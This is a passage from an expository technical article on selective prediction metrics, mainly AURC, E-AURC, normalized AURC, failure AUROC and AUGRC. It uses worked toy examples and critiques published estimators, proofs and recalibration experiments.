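For a sample, Zhou and colleagues write the weight as $H_n - H_{n-r'}$, where $H_m = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1m$ and $r'$ is the rank counted from the least confident case. A case at rank $r$ counted from the most confident has $r' = n - r + 1$, so its weight is $H_n - H_{r-1}$, or $\frac1r + \dots + \frac1n$. Dividing by $n$ gives $w_r$. A's error at rank 5 has $r' = 6$, so $w_5 = (H_{10} - H_4)/10 = 0.846/10 \approx 0.085$.

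The most confident fraction $u$ of cases receives $u(1 - \ln u)$ of the total weight. The top tenth receives 33 percent, the top 19 percent receives about half, and the less confident half receives only 15 percent.

### Accuracy and ranking in one number

A model can lower its AURC by making fewer errors or by moving its errors down the ranking. Suppose its error rate is $e$. If its confidence scores are useless, its errors land at random ranks and the AURC is $e$ on average. If it ranks every error below every correct prediction, *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* gives the approximate area as

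$$e + (1-e)\ln(1-e).$$

A classifier that is wrong half the time but orders its predictions perfectly has an AURC of 0.153. A classifier that is wrong 15 percent of the time and has useless confidence scores has an AURC of 0.150. These values are almost the same, but the first classifier needs better predictions and the second needs a better confidence score.

*When should we trust the annotation?* notes that a model with a high error rate has a high AURC even if its scores separate right from wrong predictions perfectly. Model B's three errors already come last, so 0.065 is the lowest AURC it can have at 70 percent accuracy. With a perfect ordering, Model A could reach 0.031 and beat B without changing any predictions. Researchers who want to measure the ranking more directly use E-AURC, which subtracts the AURC of a perfect ordering, or the failure AUROC, which compares the scores of right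 and wrong predictions in pairs.

### When a few confident errors dominate

Suppose one model gets nine of ten predictions right and its only error is at rank 1. Its AURC is 0.293. A second model gets its first four predictions right and the other six wrong, for an AURC of 0.262. Lower AURC is better, so the second model ranks higher even though its accuracy is 40 percent and the first model's is 90 percent.

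Real test sets have more errors, so each one makes up a smaller share of the area, but a single error at rank 1 can still raise it noticeably. Gogulapati's CIFAR-10 classifier had an AURC of about 0.0086 with 708 errors on 10,000 images. One additional error at rank 1 would have added 0.001, or 11 percent. Moving an existing error to rank 1 would have had nearly the same effect.

On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that a few high-confidence errors had reversed a comparison between two methods. The first trains the network to produce a score for abstaining. The second runs the network many times with parts of it randomly switched off, averages the class probabilities and uses the entropy of the average as its score. The first method was more accurate and ranked its errors better overall, but the second had the lower AURC. Four of the first method's 446 errors were among its most confident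 27 percent of predictions. Those four added at least 0.0005 to the area, which is what they would have added if they had all ranked at the 27 percent mark. That is half of what all 446 errors would have added if every error had ranked below every correct prediction.

Traub and colleagues looked at the images behind the most confident errors of both methods and found many were ambiguous or mislabelled. In the mislabelled cases, the network may have been right. Wrong test labels can be a serious problem for the AURC because a good model is often confident on those images, so the false errors land at ranks with a high weight.

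Wrong labels affect the AURC even when they are spread evenly over the ranking. The weights average $1/n$, so if half a percent of the labels are wrong and the model's answers to those cases were correct, the AURC and the error rate both rise by about 0.005. For a classifier like Gogulapati's, that is small next to an error rate of 7 percent but large next to an AURC of 0.0086. It is worth checking the few most confident errors by eye before trusting a small difference in area. Traub and colleagues instead propose a different measure, the AUGRC, which weights confident errors less steeply.

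### Estimating the area from a small sample

A case's true weight depends on its position in the whole population, but a test set gives only its rank among $n$ cases. Zhou and colleagues derive two ways to estimate the weight from the rank. The first averages $-\ln(1-G)$ over all the positions the case could have, given its rank. The result is exactly the harmonic weight $H_n - H_{n-r'}$, which justifies using the ordinary mean of running error rates. The second substitutes the average position, $r'/(n+1)$, for $G$ in the logarithm, which gives slightly lower weights.

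They compared both with the SELE score of Franc and colleagues, who wanted a substitute for the AURC that would be easier to minimise in training. SELE replaces the logarithm with a straight line, $r'/n$. (For the 0/1 loss this is the same sum as the AUGRC.) The toy models show how the three differ:

| | Harmonic weight | Logarithmic weight | SELE weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error at rank 1 from the top | 2.929 | 2.398 | 1.0 |
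| Error at rank 5 | 0.846 | 0.788 | 0.6 |
| Error at rank 10 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.1 |
| Estimate for model A | 0.106 | 0.099 | 0.080 |
| Estimate for model B | 0.065 | 0.061 | 0.060 |

The AURC can be more than twice the SELE score, although Franc and colleagues had published a proof that it can't. Zhou and colleagues found a counterexample with five cases, of which only the most confident is wrong. The AURC is 0.457 and twice the SELE score is 0.4. The two measures also don't converge with more data. With useless confidence scores, for instance, the AURC approaches the error rate and SELE approaches half of it.

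How fast does the ordinary estimate improve? The mean squared error of the harmonic weight at rank $r$ from the top works out at $1/r^2 + \dots + 1/n^2$. For the most confident case this approaches 1.64 as the test set grows, so that weight never becomes precise. But the average over all ranks is $H_n/n$, which does shrink. From a bound of this size, Zhou and colleagues prove that the estimated area converges on the population AURC at a rate of $\sqrt{\ln(n)/n}$. Four times as many cases a little less than halve that bound. (The paper's abstract prints the rate as $\sqrt{\ln(n)}/n$, which would be much faster. The theorem and its proof have the slower one.)

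The individual weights are also biased, too high for the least confident cases and too low for the most confident, but these biases largely cancel in the area. The top $k$ cases in a sample are a random draw from everything in the population that scores above the case at rank $k+1$, so their error rate is an unbiased estimate of the selective risk at that case's coverage. The values of $k$ from 1 to $n-1$ cover every case except the top one, and $k = n$ uses full coverage in its place. The expected area is therefore off only by the difference between the risk at full coverage and the risk at the top case's coverage, divided by $n$. If confidence is informative, the estimate is slightly too high, by at most the overall error rate divided by $n$.

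For 128 cases and a 20 percent error rate, that is at most 0.0016. Chance variation is a bigger problem, because the standard error of the area would be about 0.05 with useless scores and about 0.008 even with a perfect ordering.

Zhou and colleagues tested the estimators on trained image classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and on language models that predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews. They split each test set at random into batches of 8, 16, 32 and so on up to 1,024 cases. They computed every estimate on each batch and compared it with the AURC of the full test set. For CIFAR they repeated this with five trained copies of each network.

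The harmonic and logarithmic estimates approached the full-set value as the batches grew. On the Amazon reviews with the 0/1 loss, SELE was too low and twice SELE was too high. On CIFAR and ImageNet, larger batches did not reliably reduce SELE's error and sometimes increased it. The harmonic and logarithmic estimates also had less bias across six confidence scores at a batch size of 128. All the estimates varied more with cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class) than with the 0/1 loss.

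In this design, the full test set stands in for the population. The experiment therefore tests whether a small sample reproduces the results of a larger one from the same source, and any wrong image labels in the larger sample count as correct.

Albzour and Lam cite the small-sample caution as one reason for reporting the AURC of each fold in their study of 917 cell images. Reporting folds separately shows how much the AURC varies but doesn't reduce the bias, which is larger for a fold of 183 images than for the whole set. With the single network's error rate of 3.4 percent, the bias could reach about 0.0002 per fold, or 4 percent of the measured AURC of 0.0045.

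### Training a model to lower the area

Because the AURC is a weighted loss, a network can be trained on it directly by ranking the cases in each training batch by confidence, multiplying each case's loss by its weight and minimising the total. The 0/1 loss doesn't work here because a tiny change in the network's parameters usually leaves it unchanged. Zhou and colleagues used cross-entropy instead.

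They fine-tuned six image networks for 30 epochs (passes through the training data) in batches of 128. On CIFAR-10, ResNet18 had a test AURC of 0.0497 after fine-tuning with plain cross-entropy and 0.0447 with the harmonic weights. For VGG16 the figures were 0.0792 and 0.0706. The gains on CIFAR-100 were smaller. ResNet18, for example, had an AURC of 0.0665 with cross-entropy and 0.0653 with the harmonic weights.

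SELE weights did about as well, and on CIFAR-10 they slightly beat the harmonic weights for at least three of the networks. A poor estimate of the AURC can evidently still be a good training objective. This is plausible because Franc and colleagues had shown that, with unlimited data, a confidence score that minimises SELE ranks cases by their true risk, which is also the best order for the AURC.

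Training on the area can lower accuracy. Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, compared losses on ten combinations of network and image dataset. The AURC loss gave lower accuracy than plain cross-entropy in eight of them, by about 1 to 3 percentage points, though it also gave a lower calibration error in eight. They argue that it puts extremely large weights on high-confidence cases whose relative order mostly means little. Their alternative gives every case above a confidence threshold the same weight. It had a lower calibration error than the AURC loss in nine combinations and tied in the tenth. These results support using equal weights above the threshold to improve calibration, but calibration error doesn't measure how well a score ranks errors.

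*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* turns the weights into a reward for training language models. The model answers each question and states its confidence as a number. The training program ranks the answers in a batch by confidence, then gives each answer its harmonic weight as a reward if it is right or as a penalty if it is wrong. Using only the penalties would correspond to the plain AURC, but a confident right answer and a lucky guess would then both get zero. With rewards included, the batch average is $1 - 2\,\text{AURC}$, so the optimum is the same and every answer contributes to learning.

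In the paper, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, trained on questions that require combining several facts. Each batch had 48 questions with 32 sampled answers each, or 1,536 answers to rank. On held-out questions of the same kind, the AURC was 0.44 after this training, compared with 0.56 after training for correctness alone and 0.51 with a reward for both correctness and calibration.

Nearly all of the gain came from better ranking. The three models had similar error rates at full coverage, but the AURC-trained model's accuracy on its most confident tenth of answers was 66.0 percent, compared with 45.5 and 53.5 percent for the other two. Its average confidence was 0.89 on questions that all three models got right and 0.52 on questions that all three got wrong. The correctness-trained model's averages were 1.00 and 0.98.

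The advantage was less reliable on six other datasets. The AURC there was 0.41 with 48 questions per batch, compared with 0.47 for correctness training and 0.46 for the calibration reward, but it rose to 0.47 with 32 questions per batch. Ranking within a batch only approximates the ranking over all questions, and the paper gives no theory for how large a batch needs to be.

The paper also notes that a lower AURC doesn't guarantee more coverage at any particular risk, and its medical test is an example. The paper used 1,272 examination questions to set each model's threshold, aiming for at least 75 percent accuracy, then applied the threshold to 1,273 new questions. The AURC-trained model answered 3.0 percent of them and got 78.9 percent right, or about 30 out of 38. The model trained with the calibration reward answered 1.4 percent and missed the target with 72.2 percent right, or about 13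 out of 18. One more correct answer would have put it above the target.

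## Separating accuracy from the ranking of errors

Model B could have a lower AURC than model A because its predictions are better or because its confidence scores pick out its errors better. For the toy models, we can split the difference of 0.041 exactly. With perfect orderings, A would have an AURC of 0.031 and B 0.065, so A's higher accuracy puts it 0.034 ahead. But A's actual ordering adds 0.075 to its AURC, while B's adds nothing, so B's lower AURC comes entirely from better ranking.

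### Measuring the ranking

The 0.075 is A's excess AURC, or E-AURC, which *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* introduced together with the AURC. If $\text{AURC}^*$ is the area for the perfect ordering of the same predictions, then

$$\text{E-AURC} = \text{AURC} - \text{AURC}^*.$$

Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, divide this by the E-AURC of a random ordering, whose AURC is the error rate $e$ on average. The normalized AURC is therefore

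$$\text{NAURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}^*}{e - \text{AURC}^*}.$$

The ratio is 0 for a perfect ordering, 1 on average for a random one, and above 1 for an ordering worse than random. For A, it is $0.0746/(0.2 - 0.0311) = 0.44$, so A's ordering is 56 percent of the way from random to perfect.

The failure AUROC is the probability that a random correct prediction has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is computed from pairs of predictions rather than from the curve. A has 8 correct predictions and 2 errors, which make 16 pairs. Four correct predictions rank above the error at rank 5 and seven rank above the error at rank 9, so the failure AUROC is $11/16 = 0.69$. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, point out that psychologists have used an equivalent measure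 for decades to study how well people's confidence tracks their mistakes.

| | Model A | Model B | Perfect ordering | Random ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.8 | 0.7 | any | any |
| AURC | 0.106 | 0.065 | depends on accuracy | error rate |
| E-AURC | 0.075 | 0 | 0 | depends on accuracy |
| Normalized AURC | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Failure AUROC | 0.69 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The AURC, E-AURC and normalized AURC always put a classifier's confidence scores in the same order, because the numbers subtracted and divided by are the same for every score. The failure AUROC can order them differently. Suppose a classifier makes two errors on ten examples, ranked from most to least confident. One score puts the errors at ranks 2 and 10, and another puts them at ranks 4 and 7. The first has the better failure AUROC (0.56 against 0.50) but the worse AURC (0.203 against 0.157), because an early error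 adds more to the area. Cattelan and Silva therefore prefer the normalized AURC for tuning a confidence score, since tuning on the failure AUROC would optimise something other than the curve they care about.

### Why E-AURC still depends on accuracy

*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* proposed E-AURC so that researchers could compare confidence scores across different problems. Subtracting the perfect area does set the best possible value to 0 for every model, but the value for a useless score still varies. From the approximate formula for the perfect area, a random ordering has an E-AURC of

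$$e - \big[e + (1-e)\ln(1-e)\big] = -(1-e)\ln(1-e).$$

With a useless confidence score, a model's E-AURC is 0.049 at an error rate of 5 percent and 0.179 at 20 percent. A model with 95 percent accuracy and such a score would therefore get a lower E-AURC than model A, whose confidence score is somewhat useful.

The same thing happens with a moderately good score. Suppose half of a model's correct predictions rank above all its errors, and the other half fall at random among the errors. In a random pair, the correct prediction has a 50 percent chance of being in the top group, where it always wins, and otherwise has an even chance. The failure AUROC is 0.75 at any error rate, but the areas change:

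| Error rate | AURC | E-AURC | Normalized AURC | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 0.078 | 0.056 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.269 | 0.116 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

The E-AURC grows almost eightfold while the normalized AURC barely changes, so normalizing removes most but not quite all of the dependence on accuracy here. Traub and colleagues object that the normalized AURC is still a linear rescaling of the AURC, so it keeps the heavy weight on confident errors.

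Galil and colleagues give an example in which AURC and failure AUROC rank two models in opposite orders. One model predicts whether a stock will rise, fall or stay level with 95 percent accuracy, and always reports a confidence of 0.95. The other is right only 40 percent of the time, but reports 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. The first model has the better AURC (0.05 against 0.23), while the second has the better failure AUROC (1 against 0.5).

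Galil and colleagues regard the second model as better at estimating its uncertainty. It clearly is, but it is less clear whether an investor should prefer it. It can pick stocks without error at up to 40 percent coverage, but its selective accuracy then falls, dropping below 95 percent at about 42 percent coverage. An investor who can accept a 5 percent error rate and wants many predictions should use the first model.

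### Equal and unequal accuracy

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* that, for two models of the same accuracy, one model's ROC curve for errors dominates the other's if and only if its risk-coverage curve also dominates. One curve dominates another if it is at least as good everywhere. The ROC curve for errors plots the share of correct predictions accepted against the share of errors accepted as the threshold falls, and the area under it is the failure AUROC.

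At any given coverage, the two models have accepted the same number of predictions, so the one with fewer errors has more correct predictions. With equal accuracy, both models divide these counts by the same totals, so the model with lower risk has the better point on both ROC axes. Conversely, if the model with the dominant ROC curve had more errors at some coverage, it would also have fewer correct predictions there. Its ROC curve would then pass below the other one, which contradicts its dominance.

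The theorem applies only when one curve dominates the other. If the curves cross, the areas can rank the models differently even at equal accuracy, as when one model's errors are at ranks 2 and 10 and the other's are at ranks 4 and 7.

Even the dominance result fails without equal accuracy. If model A also got its tenth-ranked prediction wrong, its selective accuracy would stay the same at every coverage up to 90 percent and fall at 100 percent, so no user could benefit. But its failure AUROC would rise from 0.69 to 0.86, because the new error ranks below all seven correct predictions. E-AURC would improve from 0.075 to 0.051 and the normalized AURC from 0.44 to 0.22. Only the plain AURC would get worse, from 0.106 to 0.116.

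Ding and colleagues did the same thing on a larger scale. They trained a 100-layer image classifier called DenseNet on CIFAR-10, took its $m$ least confident correct predictions out of 10,000 and counted them as wrong. Each increase in $m$ gives a model that is no better at any threshold:

| Correct predictions changed to errors | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 0.937 | 0.00438 |
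| 20 | 95.1% | 0.942 | 0.00439 |
| 100 | 94.3% | 0.958 | 0.00456 |
| 300 | 92.3% | 0.981 | 0.00605 |

Ding and colleagues say that E-AURC has the same problem, and their results support this. Between the first and last rows, E-AURC falls from about 0.0033 to 0.0030, while the normalized AURC, which they did not consider, falls from 0.071 to 0.041.

They conclude that only the AURC gives a reliable comparison when the underlying predictions differ. That is a good argument against choosing a model to deploy by a ranking measure alone. A developer could also raise the failure AUROC by making a model worse on hard cases. However, the altered DenseNet's errors really are easier to separate from its correct predictions, so the ranking measures are accurate on that point. Anyone who reports a failure AUROC or a normalized AURC should report the accuracy with it, and a gain in ranking that comes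 with a loss in accuracy deserves suspicion.

### The gap at each coverage

E-AURC doesn't show where on the curve a model falls short. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* looks at the shortfall at each coverage $c$, which it calls the selective classification gap:

$$\Delta(c) = \text{acc}_{\text{perfect}}(c) - \text{acc}(c).$$

The area under this gap is the E-AURC. For model A, the gap is zero up to 40 percent coverage, then 0.200, 0.167, 0.143, 0.125 and 0.111 at 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent, and zero again at 100 percent, where the order no longer matters. These ten values average 0.075.

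The paper then tries to divide the gap among its causes. For a problem with classes 0 and 1, let $\eta(x)$ be the true probability of class 1 for a case with features $x$, and let $\eta_h(x)$ be the probability that the classifier's prediction on that case is correct. Let $A_c$ be the cases that the classifier accepts at coverage $c$, and $A_c^*$ the same number of cases with the highest $\eta_h$. The terms are:

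| Cause | Term in the bound |
|---|---|
| Label noise | Average of $1 - \max(\eta, 1-\eta)$ over $A_c$, the error rate of the best possible predictor |
| Model capacity | Average of $\lvert\eta_h - \eta\rvert$ over $A_c$ |
| Ranking | Average of $\eta_h$ over $A_c^*$ minus its average over $A_c$ |
| Sampling | A constant times $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$, for a bound that holds with probability $1-\delta$ |
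| Optimization and shift | Extra loss from imperfect training or from test data unlike the training data |

The paper's theorem bounds the gap for the whole population by the sum of the first three terms. The sampling term accounts for a finite test set, and the last term allows for practical problems.

### Checking the proof

The theorem is false as printed. One counterexample is a classifier that always predicts class 1 when the true probability of class 1 is 0.2 for every case. Its accuracy is 0.2, so a perfect ordering would have a selective accuracy of 1 at 20 percent coverage. The classifier's selective accuracy there is 0.2, which leaves a gap of 0.8. But the label-noise term is 0.2, the capacity term is $|0.2 - 0.2| = 0$ and the ranking term is 0 because all cases are equally likely to be wrong, so the three terms sum to only 0.2.

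The short proof, which also appears in Stephan Rabanser's thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, writes the gap as a sum of three averages. One, called the capacity term, is the average over accepted cases of $\eta_h(x)$ minus an indicator that is 1 when the prediction is correct. Since $\eta_h(x)$ is the probability that the indicator equals 1, this average is always zero, so the equation would leave no role for model capacity.

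The paper's extended proof first correctly splits the gap into the ranking term and a remainder, which is the perfect-ordering accuracy minus the average of $\eta_h$ over $A_c^*$. This remainder is never negative, and in the example it accounts for the whole gap of 0.8. The proof then replaces it with the same zero average. Dropping a non-negative quantity can't produce an upper bound, and nothing later in the proof makes up for it.

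The capacity term also fails to measure how far the classifier's accuracy is from the best possible. The term is zero wherever the classifier predicts class 1, however bad the prediction, because $\eta_h$ equals $\eta$ there by definition. It is close to 1 when the classifier correctly predicts class 0 on a near-certain case. The average of $\max(\eta, 1-\eta) - \eta_h$ is a better choice because it measures how much more often the best possible prediction would be right.

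With that change the bound holds, even without the ranking term. Label noise and capacity now add up to the selective risk, and the gap can't exceed the selective risk because the perfect-ordering accuracy is at most 1. Averaging the noise and capacity terms over $A_c^*$ instead of $A_c$ makes the split more useful, because all three terms then add up to exactly the selective risk, which equals the gap at any coverage up to the model's accuracy. In the example, this gives 0.2 for label noise, 0.6 for capacity and 0 for ranking.

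### What the experiments can separate

The experiments in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* change one factor at a time and measure the E-AURC, and they don't depend on the theorem. Larger networks had smaller gaps on photographs of everyday objects and of cars, and accuracy-coverage curves were lower for images on which human labellers disagreed. Shifts in the data also widened the gap. On CIFAR-10, the E-AURC rose from 0.004 on clean images to 0.106 under the most severe level of artificial corruption.

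These results are hard to interpret because each change also affects accuracy, and E-AURC depends on accuracy even when the ranking is no better or worse. The paper's test of two language models shows how much this matters. It compares versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, using the probability of the first answer token as the confidence score. The paper reports the accuracy and E-AURC, from which we can calculate the normalized AURC:

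| Questions | Model | Accuracy | E-AURC | Normalized AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 billion | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.35 |
| ARC-Challenge | 12 billion | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.35 |
| MMLU | 4 billion | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.35 |
| MMLU | 12 billion | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.37 |

The larger model has a lower E-AURC because it is more accurate. It ranks its errors about as well as the smaller model on ARC-Challenge and slightly worse on MMLU. The paper takes the lower E-AURC as evidence that more capacity reduces the gap, which is true of the gap as defined.

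The result for label noise is stronger. The paper split the MMLU questions by how well people and language models agreed on the answers. The 4-billion-parameter model had an E-AURC of 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. A random ordering has an E-AURC of at most 0.368, reached at an error rate of 63 percent, so the normalized AURC on the noisiest quarter must be at least 0.86, whatever the accuracy was. On those questions, ranking by confidence score was therefore little better than a random ordering.

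The thesis reports calibration figures on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. It compares four ways of getting a confidence score: the plain top-class probability, the same probability after temperature scaling, self-adaptive training (which adjusts uncertain labels while the network trains) and an ensemble of five networks. Calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy after sorting predictions into bins by confidence.

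| Confidence score | Small network: E-AURC | Small network: calibration error | ResNet-18: E-AURC | ResNet-18: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 0.086 | 0.142 | 0.033 | 0.052 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.045 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Ensemble | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

Temperature scaling almost eliminated the small network's calibration error and left its E-AURC nearly unchanged. It doesn't change any predictions, so accuracy is the same before and after scaling. The other two methods do change predictions, so some of their lower E-AURC may come from higher accuracy.

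The paper also trained a small helper network to predict each classifier's errors from its internal features. On CIFAR-100, the helper's advantage over the classifier's own confidence grew during training for the plain and temperature-scaled scores, but stayed near zero for self-adaptive training and the ensemble. This suggests that the plain network's features contain information about its errors that is not reflected in its top-class probability. But the test uses squared error, so the helper could also gain an advantage from better calibration without ranking the errors any better.

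### When recalibration changes the ranking

Recalibration can't improve a ranking if it preserves the order of the scores, and temperature scaling always preserves that order when there are two classes. If $d$ is the larger of the network's two raw outputs minus the smaller, the top-class probability at temperature $T$ is $1/(1 + e^{-d/T})$. A larger $d$ gives a higher probability at every temperature, so the cases stay in the same order.

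Two other common methods can change the ranking even with two classes. The first rescales the log-odds of class 1 and adds a constant. Suppose the log-odds are 2 for one case and −1.5 for another, which gives confidences of 0.88 in class 1 and 0.82 in class 0. Subtracting 1 from both log-odds changes the confidences to 0.73 and 0.92, which reverses their order. This can happen because the adjustment is an increasing function of the probability of class 1, but not of the confidence of the prediction.

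The second method, isotonic regression, fits a function that never decreases but may be flat. It gives neighbouring cases the same score wherever the more confident ones were less accurate. Fitted to model A's ten predictions, it would tie ranks 5 to 8 and ranks 9 and 10. If ties are broken at random, A's expected AURC would fall from 0.106 to 0.073. Most of that gain would probably disappear on new data, because it comes from fitting the errors of these ten cases.

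With more than two classes, temperature scaling can reorder cases because it changes how much the less likely classes count. If $z_j$ is the raw output for class $j$ and $z_{\max}$ is the largest output, the confidence is

$$s_T = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne \max} e^{(z_j - z_{\max})/T}}.$$

At a low temperature, almost all of the sum comes from the runner-up class, while at a high temperature many weak classes can together contribute more than one strong one. Halving the temperature therefore reversed the order of the two images. The image with probabilities of 0.52, 0.47 and 0.01 has one strong competing class, and the image with probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 has two weak ones.

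Both *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* and Rabanser's thesis argue that such swaps are rare in practice because two cases have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. But two cases swap whenever scaling moves the temperature past the point where they tie, and they stay swapped until their confidence curves cross again.

Cattelan and Silva found that the effect can be large. They tested 84 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used 5,000 images to tune each confidence score and 45,000 to test it, and repeated this with ten random splits. The results for two of the networks were very different:

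| Confidence score | EfficientNet-V2-XL: normalized AURC | VGG16: normalized AURC |
|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Temperature chosen for likelihood | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| Temperature chosen for AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Largest output after rescaling the outputs | 0.169 | 0.202 |

The usual way to recalibrate is to choose the temperature that maximizes likelihood. For EfficientNet, this gave less than half the improvement that came from choosing the temperature that minimizes the AURC. The method in the last row uses raw outputs instead of probabilities. It centres each image's outputs, divides them by a measure of their overall size and takes the largest as the confidence score. With this score, EfficientNet could reach a 2 percent error rate at 55.3 percent coverage, while with its original score it couldn't get below about 5 percent at any coverage.

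Cattelan and Silva suggest that networks like EfficientNet give too much probability to very unlikely classes, and that the successful scores all work by concentrating on the largest outputs. The difference between the two largest raw outputs, which ignores all other classes and needs no tuning, gave EfficientNet a normalized AURC of 0.194, almost the same as with the best temperature.

Tuning gave a noticeable improvement for 58 of the 84 classifiers. Temperature scaling also usually raised the failure AUROC of the 523 ImageNet classifiers that Galil and colleagues tested. The small effect on CIFAR-100 is therefore evidence about those networks and that way of choosing the temperature, not about temperature scaling in general.

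Before tuning, some of the 84 classifiers were more accurate than others but ranked their errors worse, so a user had to choose between accuracy and better error ranking. After tuning, a classifier's accuracy almost completely determined its AURC rank. Much of the apparent difference in how well these networks ranked their errors came from the formula for the confidence score, which a user can change without retraining the network.

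## The dispute over how heavily to weigh confident errors

Traub and colleagues agree that a single number should combine accuracy and ranking, as the AURC does, but they object to how much a few confident errors can contribute to it. They trace the problem to selective risk. In a clinic, selective risk is the chance that the classifier's answer is wrong for a patient who receives one. That patient wants to know this chance, but someone judging the whole system has to consider every patient, including those whose predictions the classifier will withhold.

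They therefore replace selective risk, the probability that an answer is wrong, with generalized risk, the probability that a case gets an answer and the answer is wrong. On a test set,

$$\text{generalized risk} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i:\, s_i \ge \theta} \ell(y_i, \hat y_i) = \text{coverage} \times \text{selective risk}.$$

At 80 percent coverage, model A answers eight of its ten cases and gets one wrong. Its selective risk is 1/8 and its generalized risk is 1/10. At that rate, about 100 of every 1,000 patients would get a wrong answer with no warning, which Traub and colleagues call a silent failure.

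Accepting one more prediction can't remove an error, so generalized risk never falls as coverage grows. It starts at 0, when the classifier answers nothing, and ends at the ordinary error rate. A low value therefore means little unless the coverage is also stated. At any single coverage, generalized risk and selective risk rank models in the same order, because generalized risk is selective risk multiplied by coverage. The rankings can differ only when the risks are averaged over many coverages.

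The average of generalized risk over all coverages is the AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve:

$$\text{AUGRC} = \int_0^1 c\,R(c)\,dc.$$

As model A accepts its ten predictions one by one, its cumulative error count is 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2. Dividing each count by ten and averaging the results gives an AUGRC of 0.08. Model B's AUGRC is 0.06. Lower is better, so B still ranks ahead of A, but the gap is smaller than under AURC, where B scores 0.065 and A scores 0.106.

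Suppose we draw a coverage uniformly at random, as Franc and colleagues do to interpret the AURC. The AURC is then the expected share of *answers* that are wrong, and the AUGRC is the expected share of *all cases* that get a wrong answer.

### Five requirements

Traub and colleagues set out five requirements for a measure that covers every threshold:

| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Task alignment | The measure reflects both accuracy and how well the confidence score ranks errors |
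| Monotonicity | Improving either of these while the other stays fixed improves the measure |
| Ranking interpretability | Ranking quality depends on how many swaps separate the actual order from a perfect one, as in the failure AUROC |
| Score flexibility | The measure works with any confidence score, including one from a separate model |
| Error flexibility | The measure works with losses other than 0/1, for instance when classes are unbalanced |

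They conclude that only the AUGRC meets all five requirements. The failure AUROC does not account for the classifier's accuracy. The Brier score, which measures the squared error of predicted probabilities, only works for scores based on the classifier's own probabilities, and it also penalizes poor calibration. The AURC, in their view, violates monotonicity and ranking interpretability.

Some published measures violate monotonicity. In 2021, Malinin and colleagues proposed an area measure that averages the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) over all coverages, with higher values better. Traub and colleagues derived a formula for its value under a perfect ordering, which gives 0.61 for a classifier that is always right and 0.71 for one that is right 56 percent of the time.

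Correcting an error or moving it below a correct prediction always lowers the AURC, because every rank has a positive weight and higher ranks have larger ones. The AURC violates the requirement only if ranking quality is measured by the failure AUROC, which can improve while the AURC gets worse.

Requiring a measure to be monotonic in the failure AUROC therefore settles much of the dispute in advance, because any measure that meets the requirement must put equally accurate models in the same order as the failure AUROC does. Someone who thinks errors near the top of the confidence ranking matter more has no reason to accept that definition of ranking quality.

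### A formula from two random cases

Traub and colleagues derive a formula for the AUGRC from accuracy and the failure AUROC. We can get it by drawing two cases at random from a population without ties. Use the confidence of one as the threshold, which makes every coverage equally likely. The AUGRC is then the probability that the other case is wrong and scores above the threshold. There are two ways this can happen:

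- Both cases are wrong, which has probability $(1-\text{acc})^2$. Each is equally likely to have the higher score, so this contributes $\tfrac12(1-\text{acc})^2$.
- The threshold case is right and the other is wrong, which has probability $\text{acc}(1-\text{acc})$. The wrong one scores higher with probability $1-\text{AUROC}$.

Adding these gives

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac12(1-\text{acc})^2.$$

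Traub and colleagues describe the AUGRC as the probability that two random cases are both wrong, or that one is wrong and has a higher score than the right one. Their formula is correct, but the probability they describe is twice the AUGRC. For example, if a classifier is always wrong, two random cases are certain to be both wrong, but the AUGRC is 0.5, its highest possible value.

For model A, the formula gives $0.3125 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.07$, and for model B it gives 0.045. The earlier averages, 0.08 and 0.06, are higher because the two draws can pick the same case from a finite test set. When that case is an error, the average over ten coverages counts it in full, because it scores at least as high as itself, while the formula counts it as half. The difference is $(1-\text{acc})/(2n)$, or 0.01 for A and 0.015 for B.

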